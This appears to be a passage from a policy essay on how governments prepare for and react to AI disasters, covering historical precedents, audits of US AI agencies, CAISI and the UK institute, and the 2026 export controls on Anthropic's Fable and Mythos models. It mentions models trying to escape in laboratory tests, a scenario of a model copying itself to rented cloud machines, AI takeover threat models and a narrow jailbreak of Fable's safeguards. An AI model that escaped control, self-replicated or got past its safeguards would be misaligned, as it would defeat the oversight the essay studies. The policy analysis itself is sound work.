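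The war removed Saddam but failed to achieve most of the government's other aims. The occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army and dismissed many civil servants, which helped start an insurgency. About 4,500 American troops and roughly 200,000 Iraqi civilians died. Iran gained influence, and the terrorist group that became the Islamic State grew out of the disorder.

### Lessons from Iraq for AI

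Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggested in 2025 that an AI disaster might affect politics the way the September 11 attacks did. He argued that the attacks made one of several competing factions dominant because they seemed to confirm its general view of the world. In his view, a small elite then chose the Iraq war without public demand for it, and the government carried it out terribly. An AI catastrophe short of extinction could therefore make extreme AI policies possible, including some with little direct connection to what had happened. For example, terrorists' misuse of AI might empower people who mainly feared an AI takeover, and they might govern badly.

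Shlegeris did not claim expertise on Iraq, but the official inquiries support much of this. The British inquiry, led by John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that Britain joined the invasion before exhausting peaceful options and that its plans for the aftermath were wholly inadequate.

Congress had made removing Saddam Hussein official US policy in 1998, by 360 votes to 38 in the House, although that law did not authorize an invasion. The historian Melvyn Leffler, in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), argues that Bush made the decisions himself, out of fear and overconfidence, and that the war's longtime advocates did not steer him into it. Cheney had defended the 1991 decision to leave Saddam in power. The September 11 attacks therefore changed some leaders' minds as well as the balance between factions. A leader's attitude to AI before a disaster may likewise be a poor guide to what he or she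 will do after it.

The public mattered a little more than Shlegeris allowed, because voters were ready to permit an invasion even though they did not insist on one. A Gallup poll in February 2001 found 52 percent of Americans in favor of sending troops to remove Saddam, and the share reached 74 percent that November, well before the administration's main campaign for war.

Iraq also shows that having a plan ready may not be enough. The State Department had organized a large study of how to run Iraq after Saddam, and its experts foresaw many of the troubles that followed. The Pentagon, which was in charge of the occupation, mostly ignored the study. A plan for responding to an AI disaster will be of little use if the officials who take charge have never read it or distrust the people who wrote it.

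### Encryption: an overreach that officials undid

American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s did much less harm, partly because people could challenge them. The government feared that strong encryption would let criminals and foreign enemies communicate in secret. Its export rules treated encryption software as a weapon, and for years companies could generally sell only weak versions abroad. These often used a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values. In 1997 a graduate student broke one in three and a half hours. The government also proposed a chip that would let it decrypt private calls, and it investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his free encryption program spread overseas.

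Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use the episode to argue against extraordinary controls on AI. They note that encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping after courts and officials eased the restrictions. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own code, persuaded a federal appeals court in 1999 that the export rules violated freedom of speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling never became final, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000.

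The officials had a legitimate worry, and police still complain about messages they can't read. But their policy was a poor answer to it, since foreign companies could sell strong encryption and anyone could copy the software. It also did lasting damage, because programmers never removed the weak export versions, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using them. Still, a rule is far easier to reverse than a war. Companies losing sales had a strong reason to fight the export policy, and Bernstein could challenge it in court.

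### Will a disaster wake governments up?

People who worry about AI disagree about what a warning shot would do. Wilkinson and colleagues, who are among the more hopeful, argue that talks on binding international AI rules have stalled and that a major crisis could quickly remove some of the obstacles. For example, Cold War tensions had kept governments from agreeing on treaties about reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another, but they agreed within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986.

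Chatham House does not expect every crisis to lead to lasting reform. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and demanded payment. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks afterward, but few international rules followed, because no international body had the job of making them. COVID-19 did far more harm but also led to little lasting cooperation. Chatham House uses these cases to derive conditions that make lasting reform more likely. The table lists these conditions and applies them to ozone as well.

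| Case | Clear cause | Harm to all major powers | Trusted experts | International body in place | Lasting international rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 crisis | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WannaCry | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Few |
| COVID-19 | Disputed origin | Yes | Often not | Weak | Few |
| Ozone | Only after the treaty | Yes, but decades away | Mostly | Small | Yes |

Three cases can suggest such conditions but can't establish them, and these three fit less closely than they appear to. The 2008 crisis harmed countries very unequally, since Canadian and Australian banks held up well and China's economy kept growing fast. Ozone fits even less well, because governments made their first cuts without a visible disaster and before they were sure of the cause. The low cost of restraint seems to have mattered more than shock. The ozone hole also returned every spring, which kept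 reminding the public of it, whereas attention to a single event fades.

Others expect governments to explain the warnings away. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of taking over would leave no chance to learn from its first attempt. Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could draw the wrong conclusion from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a virus, companies could say the answer was to build better AI for defense. People get used to lesser signs, such as models trying to escape in laboratory tests, before the behavior becomes dangerous.

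Long-Term Capital Management is the best historical support for this view. Regulators saw the kind of failure they had heard about, but because the rescue worked, they took it as evidence that the system could cope. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that COVID-19 did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research, even though a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic. Their example is weaker because the United States did respond, though slowly and only partially, by banning federal funding for much of that work in July 2026.

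An AI disaster could be just as hard to trace. Nobody might ever know whether an AI model had helped to design a virus, and a failure in hospital software might look like an ordinary malfunction for weeks. Investigators would need records from the company that ran the model, which might not have kept them or want to share them. Disruption to daily life attracts more attention than technical sophistication does. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's billing systems in 2021, Americans lined up for gasoline and the White House stepped in. A more advanced attack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but few people outside the security field remember it.

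The third view, that a disaster empowers whoever has a plan ready, fits the most cases. The US Treasury had drafted a plan to buy bad mortgage investments five months before it asked Congress for the money, and DuPont was working on CFC substitutes before it backed a treaty. Both still had to adapt. The Treasury soon dropped its original idea and put capital directly into banks, which worked better. Iraq also fits. Yudkowsky and Soares cite it with some hope because it suggests politicians could use a small AI disaster to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

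The same precedent should worry them. The September 11 attacks gave supporters of the Iraq war their opportunity without testing whether their plan was sound, and made critics easier to dismiss. After an AI disaster, advocates of a ban would compete with people who wanted a crash program to beat China or government control of the leading companies. If these groups published their plans beforehand, critics could find errors in time for them to be fixed. Any emergency measure could also leave people free to challenge it in court, as Bernstein did.

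## Audits of whether governments can carry out AI policy

A plan written before a disaster helps only if some agency can carry it out. Auditors check this by comparing what officials did with what a law or order required. Most published audits of AI policy cover the United States, where agencies have often missed deadlines even for simple paperwork. Britain's testing institute is more encouraging, though it has no more legal power than its American counterpart.

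### The first American mandates

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examines how US agencies carried out three mandates: a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers, based mainly at Stanford, divided the texts into 45 requirements, such as publishing a report within 90 days. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had met each one. When an instruction was vague, they gave the agencies the benefit of the doubt.

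They could verify that agencies had met fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. By their detailed count, the share was about 27 percent.

| Mandate | Carried out | Missed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 13% | 13% | 75% |
| AI in Government Act | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| All three | 27% | 16% | 58% |

The result is less damning because many requirements were marked "unclear", and agencies may have done some of that work without publishing it. Where the outcome was known, they had met about 60 percent of the requirements. Officials have less excuse for missing all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act. One required the government's personnel office to create a job category for AI specialists and estimate how many each agency needed. Such a category might have helped Jack Cable get past the Pentagon's personnel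 office.

The 2019 order also required regulators to publish plans describing their powers over AI. Lawrence and colleagues identified 41 agencies that probably had to comply. Five had published a plan by November 2022, 18 months after the deadline. The Department of Energy's plan had the word "None" in every section. The health department's plan listed 11 relevant laws and four regulatory actions the department intended to take, probably because it had already been working on an AI strategy.

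The order did not name the agencies it covered, so some of the 36 agencies without a plan may not have been required to have one. The researchers asked a member of the responsible committee for the list and got no answer. They blamed poor compliance on vague instructions, a lack of committed leaders and a shortage of experts. By one estimate they cite, 60 percent of new PhDs in machine learning went into industry in 2020 and less than 2 percent into government.

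### What Congress's auditors found later

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies in December 2023. By July 2025 three agencies had carried out four of them, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). GAO also counted 94 AI requirements then in force across the government, and ten groups that help oversee or advise on them. The White House budget and science policy offices, which direct much of this work, declined to meet the auditors, though the science office sent written comments.

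Agencies were also trying to follow rules that kept changing. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI contained more than 100 requirements. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and the budget office replaced its main guidance on AI that April. An agency that had worked hard to comply in 2024 may have gained little over one that had waited.

These audits are only weak evidence of how well governments would handle catastrophic risk, because most of the requirements concern how agencies buy, use and study AI. They measure ordinary administrative competence, and a government can do much better in an emergency, when its leaders pay attention and money is plentiful. The same federal government that was missing its AI deadlines ran Operation Warp Speed, the crash program for COVID-19 vaccines. But Warp Speed could draw on experienced vaccine companies and years of government research,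 and an agency with no AI specialists would have less to build on.

Several agencies have few specialists or are losing staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already found that the department could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce. GAO's October 2026 report on the Pentagon, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, recommended that the department address these staffing needs and suggested that Congress consider ordering it to follow GAO's earlier advice. Meanwhile, the armed services were under orders to adopt AI faster as part of a January 2026 strategy.

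The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would help respond to a large AI-driven cyberattack, has lost nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of its workforce, since Trump returned to office. Its acting director planned to hire about 300 (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). A technology official at the Agriculture Department said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person checking the work of AI systems (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

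Agencies also do little to learn from one another. FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says* reports that officials at every agency in a 2026 audit had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. Four of the agencies, including the Pentagon, had no policy requiring staff to record what they learned.

### CAISI: expertise without authority

CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, is the best place to look when judging how the United States would handle a dangerous one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making language models follow human intentions. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and neither the developers nor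 other agencies are legally required to act on its findings.

In 2026 CAISI also lost much of its independence. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. In June administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, although it continued testing models internally (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

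Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of CAISI's parent institute was also CAISI's acting director. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, two former officials said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the government made AI decisions.

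The move could help, since CAISI's findings have had little effect while it has been far from the president. Supporters told AP that being closer might bring the unit more prominence and money. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. CAISI has good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. But when it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have protected dangerous details or suppressed bad news. In Fukuyama's terms, CAISI has skilled staff but too little autonomy.

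CAISI's role is also becoming less clear. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), AI companies promised the administration in September 2026 that they would monitor their own models, and committed to setting up internal teams and hiring outside auditors by the end of the year. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn, quoted by AP, asks what government testing is for if companies hire their own evaluators. One reason is that a company can limit the access of an evaluator it hires, or stop using that evaluator. But CAISI's access is voluntary too, so it will have the same weakness until Congress changes the law.

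### Britain's larger institute

The UK AI Security Institute has much more money than CAISI. AP puts the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. The estimates differ mostly because AP counts only the $10 million that Congress gives CAISI each year. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

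| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times the American number |
| Vulnerabilities credited in developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several for each developer |
| Power to compel developers | None | None |

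The third row is the best evidence that the British institute does useful work. Developers publish reports on how they tested a new model. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Companies have some incentive to mention outside testers, because it makes them look responsible, but these lists are credible because specific flaws are embarrassing to disclose. The lack of CAISI findings is weaker evidence about CAISI's work, because it may have passed on findings that the companies or the government kept confidential.

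Money and staff probably explain part of the difference, but legal power cannot, since neither body has any. The British institute also has better connections within its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. A bigger testing budget would not have changed who took part in the US administration's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. CAISI had apparently tested the models days earlier, but Transformer reports that cabinet members, presidential advisers and business leaders shaped the decision and that the tests seem to have counted for little.

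Britain's arrangement is fragile for different reasons. A future prime minister could pay less attention to the institute. American companies could also stop giving it early access to their models, so it relies on the goodwill of the companies whose mistakes it is looking for.

### Bills to strengthen CAISI

Members of both American parties want to establish CAISI in law. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would do so and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it and said nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer gives another reason for the withdrawal, a House rule that kept the committee from authorizing more than $20 million. Obernolte also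 withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told the committee in July that CAISI could use more resources and that it was hard to recruit people who could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). But Congress must still appropriate any money it authorizes, and it had given CAISI the same $10 million three years in a row while AI models became far more capable.

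Writing CAISI into law would make it harder for a president to close and might help it attract staff who want a stable job, but nobody would have to follow its advice. A broader draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would put CAISI in charge of licensing private auditors and require frontier developers to have one. Even under that draft, companies could ignore their auditors' recommendations.

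### Legal power in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Office has the legal powers that the American and British bodies lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. It has hardly had time to use these powers, so there is little to audit. It also has to apply them mostly to American companies, which could delay releasing a model in Europe or ask the US government to object.

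*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) reviewed about 300 publications and concluded that Europe was underprepared. European governments and EU institutions had limited awareness of progress at the frontier, and their AI strategies were too poorly coordinated to deal with AGI. Europe also had only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, which gave it little leverage. Awareness among senior officials was improving. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that when the EU agreed its current budget, officials had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that they now expected it in 2026. Negele and colleagues recommend that she commission a report on preparing for AGI, a modest step given how little time that forecast allowed.

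China's government can compel companies more easily. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires developers to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, and reviews the services closely for political content. In 2025 a group of Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign testing institutes. Outsiders know too little about the budgets and findings of either body to compare them with CAISI. A regulator that can block a chatbot for its answers about the Communist Party may still lack the expertise to tell whether a model could help build a weapon.

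### Planning without ranking the risks

Testing institutes look for dangers in existing models, but governments also need to prepare for AI emergencies that have not happened yet. Britain's risk register is poorly suited to this because its horizon for emerging risks is only two years. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it also treats AI as a chronic problem, one that builds over time, rather than as a possible sudden emergency.

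Their alternative to ranking risks by likelihood, capability-based planning, has four steps:

1. Planners choose a type of danger and three features that can each take two values, then write a scenario for every combination. For loss of control, the features are whether the AI is in few hands or many, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has improved itself. This gives up to eight scenarios.
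2. They list things a government might have to do, such as containing computing power.
3. They ask three questions about each item in each scenario. Would it meet a need? Could a competent government do it in time without preparation? Would the response fail without it? Then they rate its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales.
4. They choose a rule for setting priorities, such as preferring whatever helps in the most scenarios.

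In the earlier example of a model that copies itself to rented cloud machines, one item to rate would be cutting off its computing power. Officials probably could not do this in time without preparation, because they would first have to find the machines and confirm their authority to shut them down. Nothing else would stop the model as reliably, so the response might fail without the cutoff. The effect would be large, and the side effects would be moderate if other customers lost service. A government that accepts these ratings should arrange the legal powers and the contacts with cloud companies now.

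Writing scenarios for every combination keeps planners from preparing only for the threats already on their minds. In the 2000s the US government derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list leaned heavily toward terrorist attacks.

In the small pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that result holds up in a larger study, a government could start on both before settling its disagreements about AI. But when the researchers counted only actions that could decide the outcome of a crisis, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and cutting off a model's deployment in 32 percent. Coordination is an easy place to start, but a government that does nothing more may be unable to end a disaster.

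The method identifies what a competent government would need, but finding out what a government actually has requires an audit. Britain could use its National Capabilities Assessment, which reviewed all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities in 2026. For the first time, a separate team tried to find flaws in the assessment. It could also cover AI if a set of AI scenarios were added, but no department has the job of adding them.

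Companies would also have to take part in any response. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for a set of emergencies. A public authority could then spot gaps, such as a cloud provider waiting for a government order that no agency plans to give. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. They have reasons to resist, since a published plan limits their freedom and may reveal their strategy to competitors. Plans on file can also go unread, as the State Department's study of postwar Iraq did.

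### What audits miss

Auditors can most easily count things such as documents, staff and completed tests. Lawrence and colleagues had to count the Energy Department's plan as published even though it contained nothing. The Global Health Security Index had the same problem when it ranked the United States first in epidemic preparedness.

Counting the tests an institute runs can mislead too, because it can learn less from many poor tests than from a few careful ones. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI, told AP that no standard process exists for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

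An agency's size is an equally poor guide to its capacity. The British institute is much smaller than a government ministry, yet its findings appear in reports by the companies that build the most powerful models. A few experts who see a model before its release can find a flaw that thousands of officials elsewhere would miss. This makes people safer only if those with the power to act on the findings do so. Brooksley Born's small agency asked a good question about derivatives, but more powerful regulators kept it from pursuing the answer.

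A more useful audit of CAISI or the British institute would record, for each serious finding, whether the developer fixed the flaw, how long that took, whether anyone delayed the release, and, if nobody delayed it, who overruled the testers. Much of this information is confidential, so the auditors would need security clearances and access to company records. They would also need to understand the tests, and GAO is still planning to hire AI experts (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*).

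## How governments have acted on frontier AI since 2023

In early 2025, the United States removed its main federal rule on frontier AI. In June 2026, it forced a company to withdraw two of the world's most capable models, a day after a worried caller phoned a cabinet member. Other governments have acted more steadily, though much of what they have agreed with AI companies is still voluntary.

### From Bletchley to Paris

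| Date | What governments did |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report their safety tests |
| November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain |
| August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act becomes law |
| January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Biden's order |
| February 2025 | The US and Britain decline to sign the declaration of the Paris summit |
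| August 2025 | The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin |
| September 2025 | California passes a law on frontier models |
| December 2025 | Trump orders federal action against state AI laws |
| June 2026 | The US orders voluntary reviews of new models, then restricts two of Anthropic's |

The first two measures came early. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level that probably no model had reached. The Bletchley declaration warned of catastrophic harm while chatbots still made elementary mistakes. But any later president can revoke an executive order, and Trump revoked Biden's on his first day back in office.

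The summit that began at Bletchley as the AI Safety Summit had become the AI Action Summit by the time it met in Paris, where the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, suggests several reasons for the shift away from safety, including new governments, other urgent business and a stronger sense of competition. A few weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones.

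The Trump administration attributes US leadership in AI to the industry's talent and the government's refusal to burden it (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Waiting to regulate was reasonable in early 2025, since none of the feared catastrophes had happened and officials did not know which rules would help. It would have been better if the government had kept the reporting duty, which cost companies little and would have shown officials when to stop waiting.

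### Europe, China and the American states

The European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Developers of the most powerful models must test them for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice explaining how to comply came out in July 2025, two months late, and Meta refused to sign it. Enforcement began only in August 2026.

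In November 2025 the Commission moved to postpone the act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Technical standards were not ready, and European companies had complained about the cost. The postponement did not affect the duties for frontier models, the part of the act that matters most for catastrophic risk.

China regulated chatbots early, with rules for public generative AI services that took effect in August 2023. In September 2025 it began requiring labels on AI-generated content. A government-backed framework published that month discusses people losing control of AI, but it is non-binding guidance. Chinese law is thus much stricter about the content models produce for the public than about whether a model could help someone cause a disaster.

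American states filled part of the gap that the federal government had left. California's governor vetoed one frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in September 2025. The new law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. New York followed in December with a similar law that sets a 72-hour reporting limit. That month Trump issued an order against state AI laws, which Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes as the forerunner of his June 2026 order. The administration argued that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. That argument would be sensible if 50 states had passed different laws, but it is much weaker when there are two similar laws and no federal law covers the same ground.

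### Two models withdrawn

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was extraordinarily good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organizations so they could fix their systems. On June 9 it released two versions of the same successor model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to anyone.

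Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday, June 11. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that Jassy happened to raise the matter on a call about something else, and that he was worried about every company's frontier models. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, citing Politico, reports that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

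Senior officials met the next day and spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three times. They wanted the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amodei said the flaw was limited and they had misunderstood it. The two sides also disagree about how long it took to reach him. Officials said Anthropic first told them he was at a wellness retreat. The company called this false, and a person close to it said he joined the talks about 75 minutes after the first call, around noon. Companies and governments could agree in advance whom to call in an emergency and who can switch a model off.

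The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes a letter that Anthropic received from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. The company now needed a license before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreign employees at its US offices, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not say what the danger was. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

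### The government's case

Officials had been losing confidence in Anthropic for weeks, according to *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post report carried by The Spokesman-Review that cites anonymous officials. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive Mythos, but Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had it, and took days to identify them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld a partner's name.

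The Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted export controls, but others in the administration thought this too drastic. Amazon's warning settled the disagreement in favor of controls, and officials asked Trump to authorize the order. Lutnick signed it because his department issues export controls, although he had played little part in the earlier debate about Mythos.

A White House official called the order "a last resort", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Another blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic said officials had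 never raised the matter.

Officials had good reason to be nervous. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for the public, and only Fable's safeguards separated it from Mythos. If those safeguards had failed completely, every user would have had a powerful hacking tool. An official deciding that Friday could also reason that a suspension, unlike a wave of successful attacks on banks, was reversible. The decision therefore depended on the technical question of how much of Mythos's ability the Amazon method released.

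### The objections

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night, Anthropic argued that the method unlocked very little. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic distinguished between a narrow jailbreak, which gets one kind of forbidden answer out of a model, and a universal one, which defeats its safeguards across many tasks. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable. Narrow ones exist for every model, so a government that recalled models over them would stop nearly all releases.

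The company later tested its claim. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the flaws. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including one of its own small, cheap models and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American order could withdraw.

This is the company's account of its own product, but the government has published no evidence against it, and outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the test. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI found both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones extraordinarily strong. If that is true, the government's own experts disagreed with the premise of the order.

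Security specialists and technology executives published a letter asking the administration to reverse its decision. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, said Fable had received the death penalty for a speeding offense. The signatories also feared that if a report like Amazon's can get a product taken off the market, companies will have a reason to discourage people from looking for flaws or to keep their findings quiet.

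Lawyers also objected that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as something to control, or access to a model as an export, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Millions of people can use a cloud model while its weights stay in the United States, whereas a machine sold abroad is shipped once. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export controls a blunt tool for this purpose. Officials used the same body of law against encryption in the 1990s, with poor results. Hoefer warns that a series of private letters can become policy without any debate.

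Few of the critics wanted the government to be powerless. Anthropic wrote that the state should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety, agreed that governments should be able to recall dangerous AI. But in an interview reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026), he called the approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

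### Back online, and the limits on GPT-5.6

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. This version, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense because the government had approved its users. Four days later he lifted the remaining controls and said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to supply computing power for testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

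The administration applied a milder version of the same policy to OpenAI. Both considered OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, roughly equal to Mythos. Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* reports that two White House offices asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving customers one at a time. He accepted the testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

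### Speed, knowledge and consistency

American officials went from a phone call to an enforceable order in about a day, whereas British ministers lost all of February 2020 after they had good evidence about COVID-19. The American officials could act this quickly because Anthropic, an American company, ran both models on computers it could control. The same order would have achieved almost nothing if Anthropic had published the weights.

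The officials knew much less than they could have. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, so the government already had people who could judge the Amazon report. They could probably have found out in a day or two whether weaker models could do the same thing. Officials instead relied on a warning that passed from Amazon's researchers to its chief executive, then to the Treasury secretary and on to the president. They were working in conditions more like those of Friedman's surveys, in which officials were badly overconfident, than those of the Canadian analysts, whose work was reviewed.

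The policy was also inconsistent. On June 2, ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary reviews of new models. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaimed any power to require licenses for AI models. An official accused Anthropic of ignoring the voluntary testing process, but agencies had 60 days to design that process and had not finished. The Commerce Department issued the order to Anthropic, while the White House made the request to OpenAI, and Gold reported confusion among AI companies about which agency was in charge.

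OpenAI showed the government its model before release and accepted the limits, so nobody needed to compel it. Fable was already public, and Anthropic had refused to withdraw it. This could explain why the government treated the two companies differently, but Anthropic also had enemies in the administration and was suing the government at the time, so hostility may also have played a part.

A pause of a few days while CAISI checked the report would have been easy to defend, but the order lasted 18 days. It cut off a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, over a flaw that apparently gave attackers nothing new. On the public evidence, the order was an overreaction, though mild by historical standards because the government reversed it within the month.

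### The supply-chain case

The lawsuit grew out of a contract dispute. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models without restrictions, because it feared they would be used for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. The dispute became public in February 2026. In March the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The designation allowed the government to stop military contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

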